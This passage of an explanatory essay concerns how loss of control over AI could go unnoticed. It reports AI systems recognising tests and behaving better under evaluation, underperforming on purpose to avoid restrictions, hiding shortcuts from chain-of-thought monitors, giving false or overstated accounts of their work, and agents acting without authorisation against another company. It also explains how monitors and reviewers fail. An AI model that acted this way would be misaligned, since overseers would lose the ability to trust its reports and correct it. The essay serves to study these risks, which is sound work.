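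The first condition can fail because control is an ability, and people can lose an ability without any visible event. A hospital with a seized-up emergency generator runs normally until the next power cut. If the oven firm's last experienced buyer retired, the stock levels and the savings report would look the same the next morning. Hospitals check for this by starting the generator regularly, and the oven firm did a similar check when it ran without its agent for two weeks.

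Even a large change can go unnoticed if nobody makes the right comparison. In the early 1980s a NASA satellite recorded very low ozone levels over Antarctica each spring, but its software flagged the readings as probable errors. Three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, announced the ozone hole in 1985. They had far fewer measurements than NASA, but theirs came from a ground station with records going back to the 1950s, so they knew what a normal spring looked like.

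The British bank Barings failed the third condition. It collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so for more than two years managers in London judged him by figures he controlled. Directors who judge a purchasing agent by a savings report it writes itself are in a similar position.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. The other evidence matters most when a system might change its actions and outputs depending on who is watching.

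A loss of control can go unnoticed in three ways. The AI system can conceal what it is doing, so that observers see no change or see misleading evidence. Reviewers can stop checking, so that nobody looks for a change. Or institutions can change so slowly that people's expectations change with them. Only concealment requires the system to do anything unusual, and the system doesn't have to plan it, because training can reward whatever behaviour overseers fail to see.

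### Good behaviour while weak

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", a scenario in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is too strong for people to stop, it acts on aims it has had for a long time.

Suppose a system has aims its developers would dislike, and can work out that they will retrain it or switch it off if it reveals those aims. As long as they can do so, its best policy is to behave well. A safe system would also behave well, so good behaviour at this stage does not show developers which kind of system they have.

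Bostrom imagined how this might look from inside the industry. For years, more intelligent systems cause fewer accidents, and people who predicted disaster keep being wrong. Developers study the newest system in a closed environment, where it behaves better than any of its predecessors. Everything they have learned suggests that greater intelligence makes AI safer, so they release the system. In terms of Carlsmith's inequality, the system's chance of success is still too low.

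Bostrom also gave a version without deception. A system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy will at first do useful work, because that is the only method it has. If it later finds a way to stimulate the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain directly, it will do that instead. Its goal never changed and it never lied, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong until the system discovered the new method.

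One objection to the deceptive version is that a system would probably acquire bad aims before it became good at hiding them, and so would give itself away early. The evidence so far fits this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that when models try to deceive or evade oversight in laboratory settings, they typically fail in basic ways or researchers detect them. But researchers can only report the attempts that somebody found. Developers who catch a clumsy attempt will also train the model not to repeat it, and that training might remove the bad aim or only make the model better at hiding it.

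### Fifty clean tests

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is unsafe. A safe system passes every test, while an unsafe one fails each test with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that an unsafe system passes 50 tests in a row is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a system with 50 clean tests is unsafe is

(0.1 × 0.077) / (0.1 × 0.077 + 0.9) ≈ 0.8%.

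The developer's estimate of the risk has fallen by more than nine-tenths. Now suppose there is an even chance that an unsafe system recognises every test and behaves well throughout. The 7.7% in the formula then becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.077, or about 54%, and the final estimate is 5.6%. If an unsafe system is certain to do so, the developer learns nothing from the 50 results, and the estimate stays at 10%.

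| Chance that an unsafe system recognises every test | After 10 clean tests | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2% | 0.8% | Below one in a billion |
| 50% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps if there is a serious chance that the AI recognises them as tests. In the middle row, going from 50 tests to 500 lowers the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, and no number of further tests would bring it below about 5.3%. To get below 1% with 50 tests, the developer would need to be confident that the chance of recognition was at most about 1.5%. Making tests harder to recognise, or finding other kinds of evidence, would help far more than running another 450 tests.

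The numbers are invented, and real tests aren't independent. A system that behaves well in one simulated office will probably behave well in the next, so 50 clean tests are weaker evidence than the first row suggests. But systems usually recognise some tests and miss others. A system that recognises nine in ten would still take five of the 50 without knowing they were tests.

### Recognising a test

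Test recognition is a system's ability to tell that it is being evaluated rather than used normally. It doesn't require much intelligence. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Repeating the test in the laboratory would not have exposed this, because the software would have reduced pollution each time. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and found that one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

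AI models have learned to recognise tests during training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do so. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models regularly identify test prompts as tests, and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. They cited OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote during one test that the task might be a test of alignment. Uuk and colleagues were more sceptical about situational awareness, but they relied largely on one study of older models.

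Developers routinely consider this problem when they assess a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI found that its models had begun to reason more about feedback and oversight, in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment. It called this reasoning "metagaming" and pointed out that it does no harm in itself. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave no differently.

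Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on this, with results the blogger called very tentative. Two Anthropic models attempted a task with a shortcut that let them score well without doing the work as intended. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Adding that line barely changed how often Fable 5.1 took the shortcut (57% of runs without it and 53% with it), but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%.

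If that pattern holds elsewhere, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test will understate its ordinary rate of shortcuts by a factor of about five. The result comes from a single artificial task, and telling a model that it is in a test isn't the same as letting it work this out. Still, on a wider set of tasks, peralice at first mistook several reported shortcuts for grading errors because the model's false accounts of its work were so convincing.

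Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower cheating rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. In peralice's experiment it was probably both, since Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts than its predecessor even without the added line.

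Another approach is to test whether a system can deceive its overseers, regardless of whether it would want to. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper on earlier Gemini models, describes tests of whether a model can reason about its own situation and about how to get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't carry out a deceptive plan in real use.

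Testing a model for stealth avoids Bostrom's problem for weak systems, but a model might fail such a test on purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Deliberately failing a test of stealth takes some stealth, though, so only models that already have a good deal of that ability can do it. The approach also stops working once a model passes, because its developer can no longer argue that it is incapable of deception and needs some other reason to trust it.

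In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic considered whether deception could seriously distort its evidence about the model's abilities and its evidence about the model's goals. It discussed whether behaviour stayed the same after release, as well as trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to see whether auditors can find it. If auditors find 18 of 20 planted flaws, they have a measured success rate, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that training produced by itself. Unchanged behaviour after release is reassuring only about systems that had a reason to change as soon as testing ended, not about Bostrom's patient system, which would wait longer.

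### Reading a model's reasoning

Most leading models write out intermediate steps before they act or answer, and a monitor can read that text. Overseers might therefore see a plan before the system carries it out, which offers a possible way around the treacherous turn. According to *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reading this "chain of thought" can expose shortcuts far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. The older model GPT-4o could monitor the more capable o3-mini, so the monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches.

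The method works only if the text reflects what drives the behaviour, and training can weaken that connection. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a common arrangement in which a model gets a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that success adds 10 points and getting caught subtracts 20. If the model succeeds half the time when it obeys the rules and 90% of the time when it breaks them, it averages 5 points by obeying them and 9 − 20*q* points by breaking them, where *q* is the chance of getting caught. Training therefore favours violations whenever *q* is below 20%.

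A monitor's average detection rate can look adequate while the model learns the violations it misses. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of violations on average, but 55% of one kind and only 5% of another. If violations of the second kind still bring a net reward, training will favour them. Baum also doubts that separate alignment training solves this, since a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them. He concludes that more training can make such a system less safe, and that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive to break the rules. His analysis shows what training rewards, which isn't always what a model learns. A developer can also change the result by making violations less useful.

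Google reported that in a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

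Anyone who judged the run by the text alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If shortcuts really increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the text didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning text, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause. The monitor had become much worse, but nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still left some trace in the text.

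Google responded with a rule that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the run as an example of why. *CoT Monitoring* had reached a similar conclusion. Training against the monitor improved behaviour at first, but with enough of it the models learned to hide their intentions and kept taking shortcuts. The rule takes little effort to follow, but developers can break it without meaning to, as Google's accident shows.

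Written reasoning may become less informative even if every developer follows the rule, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best result was on problems that would take about 6 minutes.

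AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when a monitor is present. In one simulated test, it found that recent models got past a monitor more often than older ones, and it saw no sign that this trend would reverse by itself. It still considers monitoring useful.

The decline matters most when actions alone reveal little. Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when a system's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. If the purchasing agent pays an invoice twice, the ledger shows it. If it drops a motor supplier, the order book looks the same whether it did so because the supplier had become unreliable or because the supplier was the last one that knew how to deal with the firm's staff directly. The manager has to get the reason from the agent.

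### May to July 2026

Unauthorised activity by agents at OpenAI began in May 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company opened a security incident on 5 July but missed its significance. The AI company Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had suffered an attack, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

The delay shows that a loss of control can go unnoticed for weeks at a company with skilled staff, good records and every reason to look, even when the AI is not a superintelligence. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff had found something odd but didn't know what it was part of. The case resembles that of the NASA software, which treated the ozone readings as errors. The delay also shows that an absence of reports can be weak evidence that nothing has happened. *Signals in the Noise*, dated 23 June, describes its detection methods as untested because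 nobody had yet confirmed a real incident. By then the activity at OpenAI had been going on for at least three weeks.

The concealment, whether or not it was deliberate, was far from complete, because the activity was eventually discovered. Activity that reaches another organisation leaves evidence in places its originator doesn't control, and Hugging Face could examine its own systems without relying on OpenAI's account. But it had this evidence only because it had been harmed. Agents that stayed within OpenAI's network would have had no outside victim to expose them. No one can infer from one discovered case how many others there were.

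AI companies responded by tightening the restrictions on their agents. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people can't contain what they can't see. The second claim is too strong, because restrictions can block an agent's actions even when nobody notices them, but without detection, nobody learns when the restrictions have failed.

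### One mistake among many observers

Some sceptics think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it becomes serious. A system trying to hide its aims would have to fool its developer's monitors, its customers, outside auditors, security researchers and other AI systems every time, since a single mistake could expose it. If 20 observers each had an independent 10% chance of noticing something in any given year, the system's chance of escaping all of them would be about 12% (0.9^20) over one year and about 0.2% over three.

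That is a strong argument against elaborate conspiracies by people or machines, but it is much weaker if the observers share their sources. If there is a 30% chance that all 20 observers rely on the same misleading records, the chance of escaping notice can never fall below 30%, however many observers there are and however long they watch. Monitors built from similar AI models might also miss the same things, as LeCun's protective assistants might.

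Observers also have to act on what they notice. Barings' internal auditors warned in 1994 that Leeson should not run both trading and settlement. The bank left him in charge of both and collapsed a few months later.

The argument also assumes that the system has to stay hidden for a long time. A fraudster must conceal his losses for as long as he keeps his job, but the plotters of a coup need secrecy only until it succeeds. For this reason, Baum reverses the sceptics' point that the system has to win every round. He describes the contest between models and monitors as a cat-and-mouse game that people might have to win every time, if the systems are capable enough. The sceptics have the better case while people can recover from a failure, because every exposed attempt teaches people something, but Baum has the better case if one undetected failure could be permanent.

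### Warning indicators

Intelligence services have long faced opponents who hide their intentions. During the Cold War, they listed the steps an enemy would probably have to take before attacking, such as moving troops and equipment, and watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that could signal a coming loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

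Researchers have proposed seven indicators of a loss of control. Three concern how a system treats people: scheming (covertly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned), manipulation and deception. Two more are resisting shutdown or correction, and acquiring resources without permission. The last two don't require a hidden plan. A system can competently pursue a goal it learned wrongly in training, or its alignment can gradually deteriorate in use.

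A scale from 0 to 5 then converts the cases into a warning level. At level 0 there are no indications, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At level 3 the incidents form a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. At level 5 the means of control have broken down and corrections no longer work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues deliberately didn't say which level applied when they wrote. The incident at OpenAI would be hard to place because the agents were being tested, which suggests level 1, but they did measurable harm to another company, which suggests level 4.

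A shared scale would help governments and companies agree in advance on what should trigger a response, which is easier than arguing about it during an emergency. But it would measure only detected behaviour. A country that searched harder would move up the scale without being in any more danger, and the scale would miss any concealment that succeeded. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of control might develop in ways nobody has thought of, that systems at level 4 might already be widely used, and that at the highest levels people might have too little time to contain a problem after detecting it.

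If systems hid nine incidents out of ten, the chance of all 50 incidents staying hidden would be only 0.5%. Indicators are therefore a reasonable defence against systems that misbehave often and hide most, but not all, of it. But a system that waited before misbehaving, as Bostrom described, would produce no incidents to detect in the meantime.

*Signals in the Noise* lists twelve kinds of evidence that people outside the AI companies could follow, including conversations that users publish, incident databases and procurement records. These observers are more independent than a developer's own staff. But public evidence can't reveal a loss of control reliably or in real time, because the companies hold the most revealing records. Regulators could require access to those records, although any that an AI system helped to produce would still need checking against other evidence.

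Some useful measurements concern the people around the system, so they don't depend on its honesty. The oven firm can find out how many days it could operate without its agent, how many of its staff could still negotiate a steel contract, and how long it takes to cancel an order. If the first figure falls from two weeks to two days, the directors' control has probably weakened, even if the agent has behaved perfectly all year.

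## Human review that approves without checking

Suppose the directors of the oven firm grow nervous about their purchasing agent and tell the manager to sign every order it places, not just those above €50,000. She now has 900 orders a day to sign, or one every 32 seconds. She can now refuse any order, but she can't find out in 32 seconds whether the factory needs the goods or whether another supplier would be better, so she signs nearly everything. In effect the agent decides what the firm buys, even though it hasn't hidden anything or resisted her.

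### The right to decide and the power to decide

Economists described this problem in human organisations long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board often follows the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

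Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. They have to choose one of several projects that look alike at first, although some would do serious damage. Both study the projects. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the one he likes best and she accepts it. She knows that his favourite may not be hers, but choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

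Let the principal's best project be worth 1 to her, and the agent's favourite be worth α to her on average. Leaving out the cost of studying the projects, her expected payoff is *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α. For the purchasing manager, it might develop like this:

| | *E* | *e* | Agent decides | α | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager studies most decisions | 0.6 | 0.7 | 28% | 0.9 | 0.852 |
| Agent improves, manager studies few | 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.862 |
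| Agent's choices suit the firm less well | 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.501 |

Between the first row and the second, the agent goes from making about a quarter of the decisions to making nine-tenths of them, and the firm's results improve slightly. A director who looked only at the results would see no reason to worry. In the third row, the agent's choices suit the firm less well, perhaps because of an update, and the payoff falls to about 0.50. The manager is informed about only one decision in twenty, so she would have trouble seeing why. If she had still been working as in the first row, the same change in the agent would have lowered the payoff much less, from 0.852 to 0.74.

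She stopped studying the orders because her time was better used elsewhere, not because she was lazy. Being informed about a decision gains her 1 − *e*α on average, which is 0.37 in the first row but only 0.145 in the second. Once α has fallen to 0.5, being informed gains her 0.525, more than ever before, but she can't know this unless she is already informed.

Aghion and Tirole saw a benefit in this loss of control. A boss who rarely interferes gives her subordinate more reason to look for good projects, since he is more likely to get his way. An AI agent may not need this encouragement, but the person overseeing it might. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, applies similar reasoning to whether an organisation should give the final say to a person or an AI. Even if the AI's choices suit the organisation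 better, the person has less reason to study the options once the AI usually decides, a danger the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compared to falling asleep at the wheel. Where the person's effort matters, the organisation may do better to let the person decide, or even to invest less in making the AI reliable.

A more accurate AI could lead to worse results if its reviewer stops paying attention. In a hypothetical example, an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and an alert reviewer catches 95% of its mistakes, so 0.5% of cases end badly. If an improved AI is wrong in only 2% of cases but the inattentive reviewer catches only 10% of its mistakes, 1.8% end badly. Whether this happens in practice depends on how far attention falls, which we can't tell from invented numbers.

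### Automation bias

Unlike the principal in the model, who knows when she is uninformed, real reviewers may believe they have checked something when they have mostly agreed with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it the way one would check a person's.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms and gave each one a standard score for how suspicious it looked. They also saw a suggested score, supposedly from an AI, which was right for the first ten images and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists scored about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every radiologist had the evidence needed to disagree, because the image was in front of them. No patient's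 treatment depended on the answers, which may have made the radiologists less careful than usual. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of any tool a hospital would buy, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious.

Good tools make the problem harder to correct. If a system is wrong once in 500 cases and a reviewer handles 20 cases a day, she sees a mistake about once every five weeks, and she may not recognise it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. Repeated good experiences widen the gap, and serious failures may be too rare to close it. They also report that the system's explanations don't reliably help people decide when to trust it. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* saw a similar pattern with agents.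 As an agent proves useful, its operators review it less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

People do this in their private lives too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated how likely each conversation was to leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the answers word for word. The AI also told them how many hours to wait before replying. These users had full formal authority over the messages, since only they could send them.

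Anthropic put the rate of severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Generally, people asked Claude to decide for them and it did, without pushing them into it.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more approving ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, and some users wrote that the message they had sent wasn't really them. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well. A user's satisfaction, like the firm's results in the second row of the table, can stay high while somebody else makes the decisions. However, the study mostly measured the potential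 for harm and looked at single conversations, so it can't show how many users actually lost control of anything. People who rate their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

### More output than anyone can read

Even a reviewer with no automation bias needs time. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reads before it is added.

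The company nearly reached its target after ten months. By then, about 90% of the changes were attributed to AI in its records. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The typical change had also become longer.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By the end |
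|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

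None of this showed up in the company's chosen measure, the number of changes accepted per engineer. Quality didn't suddenly collapse either. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old human review may have achieved little. Or the harm may come later, in security holes or in code that nobody knows how to modify, which He and colleagues couldn't measure. Reviewers who approved without comment may also have read good code closely and had nothing to add. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may change more slowly.

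The consequences are far more serious in war. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human" apart from giving approval. According to the officers, the main check was whether the target was a man. They also said intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found about 90% to be correct.

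The Israeli military disputed the report. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing information, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the military knew from the sample roughly how often the system was wrong, but the 20-second check could correct only a few of those mistakes, because checking that a target was male would not catch men who were listed in error.

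Kasneci and Kasneci say reviewers need time, evidence and authority. The officers said they lacked time. A purchasing manager who sees only the agent's description of an order lacks evidence, however long she looks at it. A junior buyer whose objections the directors always overrule lacks authority. In each case, an inspector would still find a human signature on the approval.

### Skill that fades without use

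A reviewer with enough time and evidence may still miss a mistake if she has lost the skill to see it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors' performance without AI changed after they started using it. They counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

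*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 but went on doing some procedures without it. The study compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

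That would be a large loss of skill in a very short time, which is a reason to look for other explanations. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and although the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, others may have remained. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

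A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), tested the question more directly and found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

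The Norwegian trial is somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed each doctor through all three stages. But it was small. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than at the start, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. The Polish doctors also kept switching between assisted and unassisted work, which may affect attention differently from losing the tool altogether. The two studies leave open whether a few months of AI use makes experienced doctors worse at finding growths, and they provide little evidence about the effects of ten years of use.

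Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without, so patients could be better off even if their doctors' unassisted skills declined. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost nothing important if they have satellite navigation. A skill matters when somebody needs it to check the machine or to carry on without it. A doctor who is supposed to catch what the AI misses can't do so if she finds less than the AI does and now looks only where it points.

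New reviewers may never learn the skills they need to check AI's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help weren't significantly faster on average, and they understood the concepts less well. They were also worse at reading code and finding errors, which reviewers of AI-written software need to do.

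### Research that AI does on AI

AI companies have more reason than most to worry about review in name only, because the work their staff approve goes into the next generation of AI. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at the company in September. Code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who needed ten minutes to read her day's code in 2024 would now need more than seven and a half hours.

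Anthropic also estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads, because writing code is different from deciding what the code should do. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. On the company's scale, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person keeps formal authority over the work, but the definition doesn't require her to understand it. The estimate also depends partly on Claude, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models.

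Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's remarks don't establish how a whole company works, but Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code declined as output grew, and accounts run by fleets of agents got far fewer comments than people did.

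Google DeepMind gave a more reassuring figure. According to *Decrypt*, the company reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute to them. This is consistent with Anthropic's figures, since an AI can write nearly every line of a program while people tell it what to change. The 88% figure suggests that people at Google DeepMind still have considerable authority over what gets built, but steering doesn't require much understanding. A manager can steer the purchasing agent by telling it to find a cheaper mill, even if she couldn't judge the contract it comes back with.

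In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argued that the loss of oversight is part of the companies' plan, not an accident they are trying to prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they want AI to do most of the work of developing AI, and OpenAI has announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People would then read the results of AI-run experiments, review AI-written reports, and try to check that the systems were still doing what they had been asked to do. Piper imagined a head of research who hasn't finished one report on the next generation of models when another arrives. According to the report, the AI has done two years' work in two weeks, and she has no other source for that claim.

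Piper's point about attention is hard to rebut, because a company with a few thousand researchers can't read everything that hundreds of thousands of agents produce, and adding agents makes the problem worse. She goes too far in treating less oversight as inevitable, since people could still make the largest decisions themselves, like the slow chief executive in Aguirre's analogy. But a chief executive can rely on employees whose interests and habits she understands, and who can contradict one another. Piper's head of research would depend on systems that nobody understands nearly as well.

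Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to distrust an agent's reports. Suppose the agent knows something that would make it easier for the principal to study the projects. If she becomes informed, she will choose her favourite project, which gives him a share β of what he would get from his own. If she stays uninformed, he gets his favourite whenever he is informed, which happens with probability *e*. He therefore gains from informing her only if β is greater than *e*. If β is 0.9, an agent who is informed 70% of the time does better by telling her what he knows, while one who is informed 95% of the time does better by keeping quiet. An agent who improves from 70% to 95% therefore has a reason to stop informing her, even though his aims haven't changed. An AI agent needn't behave like this if its training has made it candid, but the principal can't establish that from its reports.

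Reports can also mislead without any such calculation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen. Each model had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method.

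The low scores suggest that AI wasn't yet ready to take over this part of research, which gives people some time. The write-ups are more worrying for oversight, because a busy head of research might read nothing else. Epoch could tell the write-ups were exaggerated because it had run the tests itself and knew how well the human method worked. In ordinary research nobody knows the answer in advance, so checking a summary means doing the work it was supposed to save, either repeating the experiment or examining the raw data.

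### Proofs nobody has to read

In mathematics, people can safely accept work they haven't read and couldn't have produced. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. The proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on long computer calculations. After about four years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check each step.

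A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The core program that applies these rules is small enough for experts to inspect, and it works the same way whoever wrote the proof. If a dishonest AI writes a proof that Lean accepts, the theorem still follows from the stated assumptions. Checking ten times as many proofs takes more computer time but doesn't make the checks less reliable. AI systems now write many such proofs, and the reviewer doesn't have to be as capable as the author or trust the author.

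People still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant. Suppose the purchasing manager asks an AI for a program that sorts suppliers by name, along with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would pass, because an empty list is in alphabetical order. She also has to require that the new list contains the same names as the old one, each the same number of times. She can then accept any program with a valid proof of both conditions, however strange its code looks.

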